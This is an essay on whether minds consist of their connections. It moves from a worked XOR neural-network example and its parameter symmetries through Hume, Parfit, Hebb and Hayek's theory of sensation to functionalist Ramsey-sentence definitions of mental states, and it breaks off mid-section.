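# Is a Mind Made of Its Connections? The Relational View in Philosophy of Mind and in the Interpretation of Neural Networks

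## What the relational view claims

The relational view in the philosophy of mind holds that a mental state, such as the belief that it is raining or the concept of a triangle, gets its identity and meaning from its connections to other mental states. The rival view holds that a state has its character independently of other states, as a lump of gold has its chemical makeup whatever lies next to it. Thinkers from David Hume in the eighteenth century to the economist Friedrich Hayek in the twentieth have held versions of the relational view. The view gained a working model when researchers began to build artificial neural networks, whose abilities seem to lie in the connections between very simple parts.

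### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. Every connection between two units has a weight, which multiplies the number sent along it, so one unit strongly raises another's activation if the weight is large and positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Units are usually arranged in layers, with input units that receive data from outside, hidden units that do the intermediate computation, and output units that give the result.

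A small neural network can control a staircase light that has a switch at each end and should be on when exactly one switch is up. Two input units represent the switches (1 for up, 0 for down), and both feed two hidden units through weights of 1. The upper hidden unit adds its inputs. The lower one does the same but then subtracts 1, which acts as a threshold. Both then apply ReLU, a common activation rule that leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output unit adds the upper unit's activation, with a weight of 1, to the lower unit's, with a weight of −2.

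| First switch | Second switch | Upper hidden unit | Lower hidden unit | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A network can learn such weights from examples, without anyone choosing them by hand. In the usual procedure, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network may do the task well, even on inputs that were not in its training data. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the networks behind today's chatbots learn in the same general way, except that their task is to predict the next piece of a text. Training normally leaves the activation rule unchanged. Connectionists,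 who explain the mind with networks of this kind, therefore conclude that if all the units compute more or less the same thing, intellectual abilities must depend mainly on the weights (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, "Connectionism").

If we exchange the two hidden units, the upper one gets the lower one's threshold and outgoing weight of −2, and the lower one gets the upper one's. Their incoming weights are all 1, so those look the same. The lamp behaves exactly as before, because the output is the same sum with its terms in the other order. If we exchange only the outgoing weights, the network no longer works correctly, because with one switch up the output is −2 instead of 1.

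This holds for networks of any size, a general observation that *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Shuffling the units before applying the activation rule gives the same numbers as applying the rule and then shuffling. If the outgoing weights move along with their units, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. A layer of *d* units therefore has *d*! (*d* factorial) interchangeable arrangements, or 3,628,800 for ten units. A unit's threshold and weights make it the detector of both switches being up, whatever its position in the layer.

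The size of an activation turns out to be nearly as arbitrary. Double the weights coming into the lower unit, double its threshold, and halve its outgoing weight. Its activation with both switches up rises from 1 to 2, and the lamp does not change. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes of this general sort: any sufficiently regular rule for altering weights that preserves the function of every ReLU network of a given design is a combination of the two. (Particular networks with spare units have further freedom, which matters below.)

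This is a good illustration of the relational view but a weak argument for it. The exchange leaves the output unchanged because the designer gave both hidden units the same activation rule. If one had a different rule, exchanging them would generally change the output. Brains contain many kinds of neuron, and hormones and neurotransmitters affect how those neurons behave. Connectionist models mostly leave out these details. A unit's threshold also looks like a property of the unit itself. Engineers often rewrite it as the weight of a connection from an extra unit that is always on, which makes it a relation too, but a critic could fairly say that this changes only the notation.

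### Relational to what?

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it purely because of how that thing is, whatever else exists. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) is mass, whereas weight is extrinsic because it depends on the pull of other bodies. The philosopher David Lewis suggested testing for the difference by imagining perfect duplicates, which share all their intrinsic properties but may differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ, as when a man is an uncle but his duplicate has no nieces or nephews.

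A relational property can also be intrinsic, although many writers treat the two terms as opposites. Most people have longer legs than arms, which is a relation between their limbs but still a fact about them alone. In a neural network, a hidden unit's connections are extrinsic to that unit, since a duplicate of it on its own would have none, but they are intrinsic to the network as a whole, since a perfect copy elsewhere would have the same weights. So someone can hold that each thought depends on its relations to other thoughts and also that a person's whole mind depends on nothing outside that person. The philosopher Tyler Burge attacked the second view, called individualism about mental content, in 1979.

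This is why it matters whether a theory appeals to internal or external relations. Internal relations hold among the states of one system, while external relations connect those states to the body and the world. Nothing inside the little network is specific to staircases. The same units and weights could be used in a machine that rings a bell when two judges disagree, with an input of 1 for "guilty" and 0 for "not guilty". If the network's output means that the lamp should be on, that is presumably because the network is wired to the switches and the lamp.

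Many theories of representation rely on external relations of this kind. According to Millière and Buckner, these theories have converged on two conditions. An internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to guide its behavior. But these conditions don't settle what counts as an error. If flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too, the frog might sometimes be mistaking a bee for a fly, or the state might correctly represent "fly or bee." The usual answer appeals to the state's function, which depends on another relation, to the past in which evolution or learning selected the state to detect something.

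An argument that meaning depends on the outside world counts against the view that internal relations are enough to determine meaning, but it doesn't show that meaning is intrinsic to single states. Many critics of the internal version of the relational view propose a different set of relations instead.

### Being part of a mind and being needed for one

The relational view is a claim about constitution, meaning what a thing consists in. It holds that a mind is made of its connections, which goes further than the uncontroversial claim that brains need their connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry uses a scone to illustrate the difference between causing something and being part of it. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone.

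The hardest test of the distinction came in the debate over the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner relies on it as others rely on their brains. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accused Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. As a counterexample, they noted that the nerve cells leading to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

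Defenders of the relational view can make a similar mistake by inferring that a mental process consists of connections because it depends on them. Suppose a surgeon cuts certain connections and the patient loses a memory. The memory depended on those connections, but cutting off the patient's oxygen would destroy memories too, and no one thinks memories consist of oxygen. Finding that a pattern of connections always accompanies a thought isn't enough either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on theories that tie the mind to body and environment, describes a demanding standard under which a feature constitutes a mental process only if the process could not exist without it in any possible world. Experiments can make such a claim more or less plausible, but they cannot establish it directly, so its defenders also need arguments. Some philosophers, including Anthony Chemero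 and Shaun Gallagher, would use a weaker standard that counts tight two-way causal loops as a form of constitution, which makes the relational view easier to defend but much less surprising.

It is hard to say whether learning only causes a network's states or also helps make them what they are. Training produces a network's weights, but a copy with the same weights computes the same function without being trained, which suggests that training is only a cause. Yet if a state's meaning depends on what learning selected it to do, as in the answer to the frog puzzle, then its history helps determine its meaning, and the untrained copy's states may mean nothing.

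### Three claims under one name

People who say that relations make the mind may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for a weaker claim is often used to support a stronger one.

The weakest claim, the identity claim, is that a state's relations determine which state it is. For example, the hidden unit that comes on only when both switches are up can be identified from its connections and threshold, wherever it is located. Two different states with all the same relations would count against the claim, and a network can contain what may be such a pair. Replacing the lower hidden unit with two copies, each with an outgoing weight of −1 instead of −2, leaves the lamp working as before. No list of connections can tell the copies apart, yet there are two of them. A defender will answer that these are two instances of one kind of state, and that the claim was always about kinds. That seems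 right, but it narrows the claim, because relations then determine what kind of state something is without determining which one it is.

The meaning claim adds that relations also fix what a state means. Its best-known form is conceptual role semantics, on which a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in inference alongside other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to language models in 2022. As Millière and Buckner report, they pointed out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world, and argued that text alone could teach a model such roles. A pair of systems with the same relations but different contents would be evidence against the meaning claim. The staircase light and the disagreeing judges are such a pair if only internal relations count, but not if the wires to the outside are included.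 However, such a tiny network may make the internal version look worse than it is, since two inputs and a lamp can be interpreted in almost any way, while a system with millions of interlocking states might allow far fewer interpretations. The meaning claim would also be in trouble if two people with very different webs of belief can share a concept.

The strongest claim is that relations fix everything about a mind, including what its experiences are like. Bertrand Russell in 1927 and Arthur Eddington in 1928 held that physics describes how things relate to one another but not their intrinsic nature. This raises a worry for the relational view, because the look of red or the feel of pain can seem to be an intrinsic quality that a description of relations would miss. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, have denied that experience has such intrinsic qualities.

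Versions of this claim about experience differ over which relations matter. In one version, an experience of red is what it is because of its similarities to and differences from other experiences, such as those of orange and green. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, instead looks to relations within a single experience. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), an experience is a structure of distinctions and the relations that bind them, as when one sees a hand on a book, and it has that structure without reference to any other experience. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary, with comparisons between experiences supporting the account of a single one. The theory is a useful counterexample to the habit of classing every structural account as extrinsic, because its structures consist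 largely of relations but are intrinsic to the experience that has them.

The classic objection to the experience claim is that two people's colour experiences could be inverted relative to each other. A post on the forum LessWrong, *inverting qualia with group theory*, models this by writing a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and swapping the first with the last. If two people could differ in this way while every relation among their experiences stayed the same, relations would not determine what experience is like. But it is hard to show that every relation would stay the same.

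That difficulty also affects the other two claims, because two systems can have "the same relations" in one sense but not in another. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden units on the staircase problem, known in computer science as XOR. They found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. For each network they computed a similarity structure, which records how alike the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. These structures were almost uncorrelated between the two families. The families compute different outputs for inputs other than 0 and 1, but the team also built larger networks that compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated similarity structures, as well as networks that compute different functions and have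 very similar structures.

In the staircase network, the similarity between hidden states can change while their causal role in producing the output stays the same. When only one switch is up, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, whichever switch it is. Adding a third hidden unit that copies the first switch, multiplied by ten, and has an outgoing weight of zero moves these two cases far apart without affecting the lamp. This changes what the hidden states mean if similarity structure fixes meaning, but not if only causal role in producing the output counts. Theiss and colleagues also found that the ambiguity goes away under certain conditions, roughly when a network must do its job with the smallest possible weights, so the two kinds of relation need not always diverge. Anyone who proposes a counterexample still has to specify which relations it holds constant.

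All of these claims still require parts, because a connection has to connect something. The two sides disagree about why the parts matter. On the relational view, a unit matters only as the occupant of a position, so anything that turned the same inputs into the same outputs could replace it. Even the activation rule, the only thing that had to stay fixed when hidden units were exchanged, is on this view a fact about how a unit responds to other units. Opponents reply that something must do the responding, and that two occupants of the same position might still differ in a way that matters to the mind they belong to.

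## From Hume's bundle to Hayek's order of sensations

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a mind is only its thoughts and feelings and the relations among them. He did not think that these relations make each thought or feeling what it is, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued this two centuries later and gave a detailed account of how a nervous system could produce sensations from connections alone.

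### A bundle of perceptions

Many philosophers of Hume's day believed that everyone is directly aware of a self, a single thing that has experiences and stays the same while they change. In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reported that whenever he looked into himself he found heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but never a self that had them. He called all these experiences perceptions, and concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", which follow each other extremely fast.

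Hume also argued that we have no genuine idea of a lasting self. He held that every genuine idea copies an impression, his word for a direct sensation or feeling. An idea of a lasting self would have to copy an impression that stayed the same throughout life, and no one has such an impression. He also thought that perceptions don't need a self to support them, because each is distinct from the others and could exist without them.

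To explain why we treat a lifetime of separate perceptions as one person, Hume began with simpler cases. People call a ship the same ship after repairs have replaced much of its timber, and an oak the same tree although it keeps nothing of the sapling. If a brick church falls down and the parish rebuilds it in stone to a modern design, people may even call it the same church, although the two buildings share only their relation to the parishioners. Hume argued that our thought moves so smoothly along a series of related things that we mistake the series for one unchanging thing. He thought we make the same mistake about a mind, and in this sense he called its identity "fictitious".

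Hume thought the relations that matter in a mind are resemblance and causation. Memory supplies resemblance by filling our present thoughts with images of past ones. Perceptions also cause one another, as when a pain leaves behind an idea of pain, which then produces fear. Hume thought these causal links extend beyond what we remember. He pointed out that hardly anyone could recall what they were thinking on 1 January 1715, yet no one concluded that a different person had lived through that day.

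Hume compared the mind to a republic. A republic can replace its citizens, its laws and even its constitution and still be the same republic, because its members are tied together by government and give rise to successors. In the same way, a person can change in character and opinions and still be the same person, because each stage of the mind causes the next.

Hume's account is relational about the whole mind, but not about its parts. For him, a pain is a pain whatever else the bundle contains. In the 1740 *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, he asked readers to imagine a creature with a simpler mind than an oyster's, whose only perception is thirst. He saw no difficulty in conceiving of it, and argued that if the creature has no self, adding more perceptions will not produce one. On the strongest relational view, the creature would be impossible, because a thirst that differed from nothing else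 would not be thirst.

### What ties the bundle together

In the same *Appendix*, Hume admitted that he had lost confidence in his account. He still accepted his arguments that the self consists of separate perceptions, but when he tried to explain what unites them, he wrote, "all my hopes vanish". He could neither give up nor reconcile two principles: that distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives any real connection among distinct existences.

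These principles do not contradict each other, and scholars disagree about what worried Hume. A common interpretation is that his account had become circular. If the only bond among perceptions is the ease with which thought passes from one to the next, a mind must seemingly already exist to make that transition. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* traces the problem to Hume's assumption that associative connections are not strong enough to justify his picture of the mind as a system linked by cause and effect. The problem troubled him until at least 1746.

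Hume thought the difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to some simple underlying thing, or if we could perceive real connections among them. Twentieth-century theorists looked for the bond in the nervous system, where fibres join one cell to another whether or not anyone perceives the connection. This avoids the circularity because no mind has to do the joining. Hume could still object that when one nerve cell sets off another, we observe only that the second regularly fires after the first.

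The English philosopher Derek Parfit, who defended a descendant of Hume's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was less interested in what unites a mind than in which relations we have reason to care about. He defined psychological connectedness as direct links such as remembering yesterday's lunch, acting on an intention formed last week, or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and it is strong if there are at least half as many links as people normally have from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. An old woman who remembers nothing of being six has little connection to the child she was, but each day of her life connects strongly to the day before, so she is psychologically continuous with that child.

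Parfit tested these ideas by imagining that he is one of identical triplets. His two brothers' brains have been destroyed, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Suppose that each half is enough to preserve his memories and character (which is doubtful for real brains). Both of the people who wake up remember his life and mean to finish his book. He cannot be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet it would be strange to call the operation his death, because he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it is hard to see why the success of the other should change that.

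Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity matter, not identity, and he has as much of both with each patient as anyone has with their own future self. The case shows the difference between internal and external relations. Parfit's links to one patient are the same whether or not the other operation succeeds, but whether that patient is Parfit seems to depend on the other operation. Critics can accept this account of branching and still hold that a person is an animal or a brain, which no amount of psychological continuity can replace. Like Hume, Parfit also mostly took the mental states themselves for granted. His theory concerns how memories link a life together, and leaves open what makes a particular memory about lunch.

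### From associated ideas to connected cells

Hume had described association without trying to say what happens in the brain. In *Observations on Man* (1749), the physician David Hartley proposed that sensations are vibrations in the nerves and brain, and that when several occur together often enough, any one of them can later call up faint copies of the others.

James Mill, in his *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind* (1829), used association to explain nearly all of mental life. On his account, the idea of a wall consists of the ideas of brick, mortar, position and quantity, and the idea of a house contains many such compounds. The parts keep their character inside the whole, even if familiarity stops us from noticing them.

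His son John Stuart Mill disagreed about some cases. When the seven colours of the prism follow one another quickly enough, people see white, but they do not see the seven colours in it. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he wrote that the colours generate white rather than compose it. He called this mental chemistry, because water likewise lacks the properties of the hydrogen and oxygen that form it. If he was right, psychologists could not work out what a complex idea is like by adding up its ingredients, and would have to study it directly. This goes some way towards the relational view, because what an element contributes depends on what it combines with. But Mill's elementary sensations still had characters of their own before they combined.

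The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a neural mechanism for association in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together become a "cell assembly", a group in which activity in some members sets off the rest and can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone. Someone learning to see a triangle looks from corner to corner, and Hebb suggested that each corner acquires its own assembly. As these assemblies are repeatedly active one after another, they give rise to a further assembly for the whole triangle. In his account, a train of thought is a sequence of assemblies, each helping to set off the next.

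A cell belongs to an assembly because of its connections, and it can belong to many assemblies at once. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, reports that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman raised the same empirical objection to Hebb's learning rule and to Hayek, that correlated firing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a connection to change. If Edelman is right, connections form in a more complicated way than Hebb or Hayek supposed, but a cell's role could still depend on them.

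### Impulses that differ only in position

Hayek had his idea as a student in Vienna around 1920. He had been reading the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, who counted sensations among the basic elements of the world, and concluded that Mach's analysis of perception left no role for these elements. He wrote a draft, put it away, and returned to it about thirty years later. Hebb's book appeared when Hayek had almost finished, and was so similar that Hayek wondered whether to publish. He explained in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that he went ahead because the extensive physiological detail in Hebb's book had obscured the general principle.

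Hayek started from the fact that physicists and our senses sort events differently. Physicists sort them by their effects on one another, while our senses sort them by how they seem to us. For example, many different mixtures of light look white, and the same vibration can be a sound to the ear and a tremor to the skin. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, but colours form a circle, closed by purples that match no single wavelength. Something in the organism must be re-sorting the events, and Hayek wanted to explain how this happens.

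In the 1830s, the physiologist Johannes Müller argued that a sensation depends on which nerve is active and not on what excited it, so nerves do not carry a trace of the stimulus to the brain. (A blow to the eye makes people see light.) But Müller also suggested that each sensory nerve has a quality of its own, and many of his readers inferred that the impulses themselves must differ in kind. Hayek thought they were repeating the mistake Müller had argued against, by attributing the differences between sensations to the impulses instead of the stimuli. As far as anyone knew, impulses were all alike, at least within a single sense. Hayek wrote that if a surgeon cut two sensory fibres and joined the lower part of each to the upper part of the other, both would still work but their effects would change places. Similarly, exchanging the outgoing weights in the staircase network gave each hidden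 unit the other's effect on the lamp.

Hayek's argument can hold even if impulses differ in some ways. Physiologists who found such differences would still have to explain how the differences changed the impulses' effects on one another, and those effects might just as well depend on the wiring. Hayek concluded that an impulse gets its quality from the position of its fibre in the whole nervous system.

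### Sorting without similarity

To explain how position could produce a quality, Hayek used a minimal notion of classification. A system puts two events in the same class if they have the same effect in it, regardless of their other similarities or differences. He imagined a machine that sorts balls, each a different size. It always drops balls with diameters of 16, 18, 28, 31, 32 and 40 millimetres into one container, and balls of 17, 22, 30 and 35 millimetres into another. All that distinguishes one group from the other is where the machine puts them.

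A more elaborate machine might respond with coloured lights. A ball that turns on both a red and a green light belongs to two classes at once, and a ball that turns on a green light when it arrives alone might help turn on a blue one when it arrives with certain others. Another machine could then sort the lights.

In the brain, impulses do this sorting by setting off other impulses. Hayek called the impulses that a given impulse tends to set off its "following". Suppose that impulse A sets off impulses 1, 2, 3 and 4, B sets off 1, 2, 5 and 6, and C sets off 3, 4, 7 and 8. A shares half its following with B and the other half with C, so it is equally similar to both, but in different respects. B and C share none of their following, so they do not resemble each other at all. Some connections can excite the next cell only in combination with others, and some suppress activity, so impulses can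 also be more or less similar, or directly opposed.

Two impulses with exactly the same following would feel the same. Hayek once thought that the pressure on two teeth that meet when the jaw closes was an example, because he could tell which tooth was involved only by touching them, but he wrote in 1952 that he could no longer check. The two sensations would be two instances of one kind, like the duplicated hidden unit in the staircase network.

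Because an impulse can both sort other impulses and be sorted itself, the sorting can continue through many levels. The brain can also respond in the same way to different pairs of impulses if the members of each pair are related in the same way. Hayek thought this is why we recognise a tune in a new key, although every note has changed. The Gestalt psychologists had treated the perception of tunes and shapes as a special problem, but Hayek replied that a single tone raises the same problem, since the brain has to treat different impulses as equivalent there too.

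Hayek's theory is strongly holistic. People call colours warm and tones bright, and subjects in one experiment he cited could find a tone as bright as the smell of lilac. He concluded that a complete description of any one quality would have to include the relations among all of them.

### Linkage, map and model

According to Hayek, the necessary connections form when impulses occur at the same time. He called this effect a linkage rather than an "experience", because there is nothing yet to experience. An impulse that arrives in a brain without connections has no following, and so no quality. It can only leave a physical trace connecting it to whatever else is active. After many such events, the same impulse has a place among the others, and its arrival amounts to seeing a colour or feeling cold. "We do not first have sensations which are then preserved by memory", Hayek wrote, translating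 his draft of 1920. In his view, purely physiological memory turns impulses into sensations, so he rejected the picture of memory as a store of past images.

Linkage is supposed to explain why physically similar stimuli usually seem alike. Light of neighbouring wavelengths often reaches the eye together, so the corresponding impulses come to share much of their following. But Hayek did not really explain how the brain distinguishes things that are alike from things that merely occur together. Lightning and thunder regularly occur together, for example, but they do not seem alike. He could answer that two impulses become similar only if they generally occur with mostly the same other impulses, even if they never occur with each other. That is more plausible, but it means that the quality of a sensation depends on very broad patterns in the environment and not just on what it often occurs with.

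Over time, linkages produce what Hayek called the "map", the lasting network of connections that records which kinds of event have occurred together. It resembles a schematic railway map, which shows how to get from one station to another but not how far apart they are. The map is also inaccurate, because the sense organs miss many events and confuse others, each brain is exposed to only part of the world, and many of the signals it receives come from its own body. Some connections may also be easier to form than others, and lower centres have already sorted much of what reaches the higher ones.

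The "model" is the pattern of impulses running through the network at a given moment, which represents the organism's present surroundings. Hayek compared it to identical pieces in a war game. Each piece matters only because of where it stands on the map, but as the pieces move they leave tracks that slowly alter the map. In a neural network, the connection weights correspond to Hayek's map and the activations to his model.

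The model also anticipates events, because each impulse tends to set off others that represent what has usually come next. New signals from the senses then correct these expectations. Hayek described the model as constantly trying out possible developments, so that the organism can act according to the probable consequences. The effect of a new stimulus therefore depends on what the brain already expects.

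### Is there a core of pure sensation?

If a sensation consists only of its relations to other sensations, then explaining red in terms of green, warmth and so on is circular and never reaches the physical world. To avoid this, Hayek looked for an isomorphism, a relational structure that two systems share. A net of rubber threads keeps its structure when stretched or crumpled, as long as no thread breaks and no new knot forms. Hayek argued that the relations among nerve impulses could match those among sensations in this way. He also held that the two orders are identical, so there are no mental items in addition to the impulses.

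That last step depends on Hayek's claim that sensations have no character apart from their relations, since two things can share a structure without being the same thing. Most psychologists accepted that learning affects what we perceive but assumed that it adds to a core of pure sensation. Bertrand Russell had written in 1921 that independence of past experience was the essence of sensation. Hayek thought the core was an unnecessary fiction. If learning can change how one sensation differs from another, he argued, the same process can explain how those differences first arose.

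Hayek also argued that every intelligible question about a sensation is about how it differs from others. To find out whether people are colour-blind, we test whether they can distinguish red from green. We could not test how red looks to them in some absolute sense. The chemist C. E. K. Mees had imagined a scientist, deaf from birth, who works out the whole theory of music from vibrations in the air but never learns that there is such a thing as hearing. Hayek replied that the scientist would also have to discover which notes musicians treat as alike and which combinations they prefer, and in doing so would learn a good deal about how music sounds.

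Hayek admitted that sounds may have attributes that a deaf scientist cannot learn about. He denied only that such attributes could raise a scientific problem, because by definition they make no difference to anything else. But attributes that science cannot investigate may still exist. Hayek's better reply was that hearing a chord involves far more distinctions than anyone could describe, so the deaf scientist is only missing more relations. This may be right, but no one could complete the list of relations to check whether anything is left over. His argument that learning makes the core unnecessary is stronger, although it mainly shows that creatures could tell sensations apart without a core. Modern structural theories of experience face the same difficulty.

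### Did Hayek anticipate connectionism?

Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, found several similarities between Hayek's account of the brain and connectionist networks. In both, a unit's role depends entirely on its place in the whole. Neither has a separate store of memories, because past experience survives only as changed connections. Hayek's inhibiting connections correspond to negative weights. He also thought that a mind could be made of electrical, chemical or other parts, provided they could trigger one another in the right order. However, Smith does not distinguish the map from the model, which Hayek carefully separated, and so misses their parallel with a network's weights and activations.

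Marsh thinks Hayek's 1920 draft undermines the usual claim that connectionism began with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of nerve cells in 1943. The draft may show that Hayek had the idea earlier, but he did not publish it at the time, so it can hardly have influenced McCulloch and Pitts. *The Sensory Order* did reach at least one pioneer, Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early learning network called the perceptron and discussed the book in 1958. According to Marsh, Rosenblatt valued it as a suggestion of what to investigate, not as a finished theory.

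That assessment seems fair, because Hayek had no mathematics of learning. In the staircase light example, across the four combinations of switches, the lamp is on half the time whether a given switch is up or down. A rule that only strengthens connections between things that occur together would therefore not pick up any relation between either switch and the lamp. The network needs a unit that responds to a combination of switches. Hayek allowed for such responses but gave no procedure by which a brain could discover which combinations are useful. The connectionists of the 1980s used backpropagation to find them, which requires an error signal that his theory does not contain.

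Another worry is that if everything connects to everything else, activity might spread out of control. The neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster, who greatly admired Hayek's theory, warned of this "connective explosion". He later told Marsh that he had probably exaggerated the danger, since connections become sparser and weaker farther from the active area and the brain has many ways of inhibiting activity.

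Smith's own objections are more philosophical. He complains that it is people, not nervous systems, that perceive and remember, but this objection would count against much of neuroscience. A more serious objection is that Hayek did not clearly distinguish a brain state that mirrors the structure of something from a thought about it. Smith also doubts that Hayek could explain why sensations are so stable and so similar from person to person. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver, who wrote the book's introduction, had expected experimenters to create entirely new sensory qualities, and Smith replies that this seems impossible.

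Smith goes too far when he says that Hayek's account amounts to a blank slate. Hayek believed that many connections form during the evolution of the species, and treated the brain as initially unconnected only to simplify his explanation. Still, he held that no two brains have quite the same map and that every map keeps changing. He thought people could understand each other despite this, as two walkers with different maps of the same region usually can. The comparison explains how the walkers can agree on a route, but not how similar two people's maps must be for the same red to look the same to both.

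In *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism*, Rust argues that all such comparisons misconstrue Hayek's aim. Philosophers such as John Searle take the physical world to be fundamentally real and ask how consciousness can fit into it. Rust denies that this was Hayek's question. Hayek did doubt that the word "real" had any clear meaning here, and distinguished only between how events affect one another and how they affect us. Yet he also expected the mental order to turn out to be part of the physical one, which brings him closer to Searle than Rust allows. In any case, Rust's warning concerns the theory's purpose, and Hayek's mechanism resembles a connectionist network whatever that purpose was.

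Smith thinks the most important similarity is how little we can understand of either system. Hayek thought that we could explain the general principle of how a mind works but never follow its workings in detail. Smith saw the same limit in trained networks, because we know their numbers but cannot put their workings into concepts. Hayek had said much the same about economies. When a raw material becomes scarce, prices lead thousands of people to use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. Smith suggests that nerve impulses, like prices, are abbreviated signals that matter because of their place in a larger system. Unlike Hume's commonwealth, which had a government, a market has no one in charge. But as Smith points out, a market is the unintended result of intentional actions, and minds cannot first have arisen that way because there was no one yet to intend anything.

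## How a role among other states can define a thought

Hayek faced the worry that explaining each sensation through the others is circular. Functionalists, who became prominent in the philosophy of mind from the 1960s, worked out how to define many mental states together without circularity. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, including other mental states.

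### Why a definition of one state needs the others

Logical behaviourists tried to define mental states one at a time. On their view, "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. The standard objection is that what a belief or a pain leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. People in agony can also keep still, and actors can moan without feeling anything. A definition of a mental state therefore has to mention the person's other beliefs and desires too.

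Hilary Putnam developed this idea in the 1960s with computers as his model. Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, explains it with a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two internal states, and a "machine table" lists everything it does:

| State when a 1 arrives | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | "Even" | S1 |

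S1 is defined only as the first of two states related to each other, to the input and to the outputs in this way. The machine could consist of gears or transistors, so S1 might be a mechanical state in one machine and an electronic state in another. But not everything that passes through two states in a row has S1 and S2. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, we could label its condition at the first shout S1 and its condition at the second S2, and treat the heat it gives off as its output. Unlike the machine's table, these labels don't imply anything about what would have happened if the input had been different.

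Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed as an empirical hypothesis that pain is a state of this kind, and that it is a state of the whole organism. His tables give probabilities instead of certainties. He thought that a creature capable of pain would also need sensors that normally signal damage, and a strong preference against receiving their signals. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature that feels pain, he excluded anything whose parts each have such an organisation of their own.

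The rival hypothesis was that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam objected that this state would then have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. He admitted that this could happen, since octopuses and mammals independently evolved very similar eyes. But the hypothesis had to hold for every mental state. It would fail if hunger, for example, had a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state would differ in this way. His argument depends on this prediction about biology, and it counts only against people who expect a mental state to be the same physical state in every species.

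### A toy theory of pain and anxiety

Block's machine is in exactly one state at a time, but a person can be hungry, worried and in pain at once. Most functionalists have therefore preferred a method from David Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), which builds on an idea of Frank Ramsey's.

Lewis began with a detective in a country house who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names, but they understand them by the end because the story gives each one a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. Lewis stressed that the listeners deduce this, rather than merely adopting it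 because it makes for a simpler theory.

He thought that everyday psychology introduces mental terms in the same way. For a theory small enough to write out, we can borrow one that Block calls moronic, in which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". Let us add that anxiety causes nail-biting. As a single sentence, the theory is:

*Sitting on a tack causes pain, pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch", and anxiety causes nail-biting.*

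Now replace the two mental terms with the variables P and Q, and put "there are" in front:

*There are states P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, P causes Q and saying "ouch", and Q causes nail-biting.*

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It mentions tacks, noises, nails and causes, but contains no mental terms. If T[P, Q] stands for everything after "such that", and ∃ for "there is", the sentence is ∃P ∃Q T[P, Q], and the definitions follow from it:

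*Someone is in pain if ∃P ∃Q (T[P, Q] and the person is in P).*

*Someone is anxious if ∃P ∃Q (T[P, Q] and the person is in Q).*

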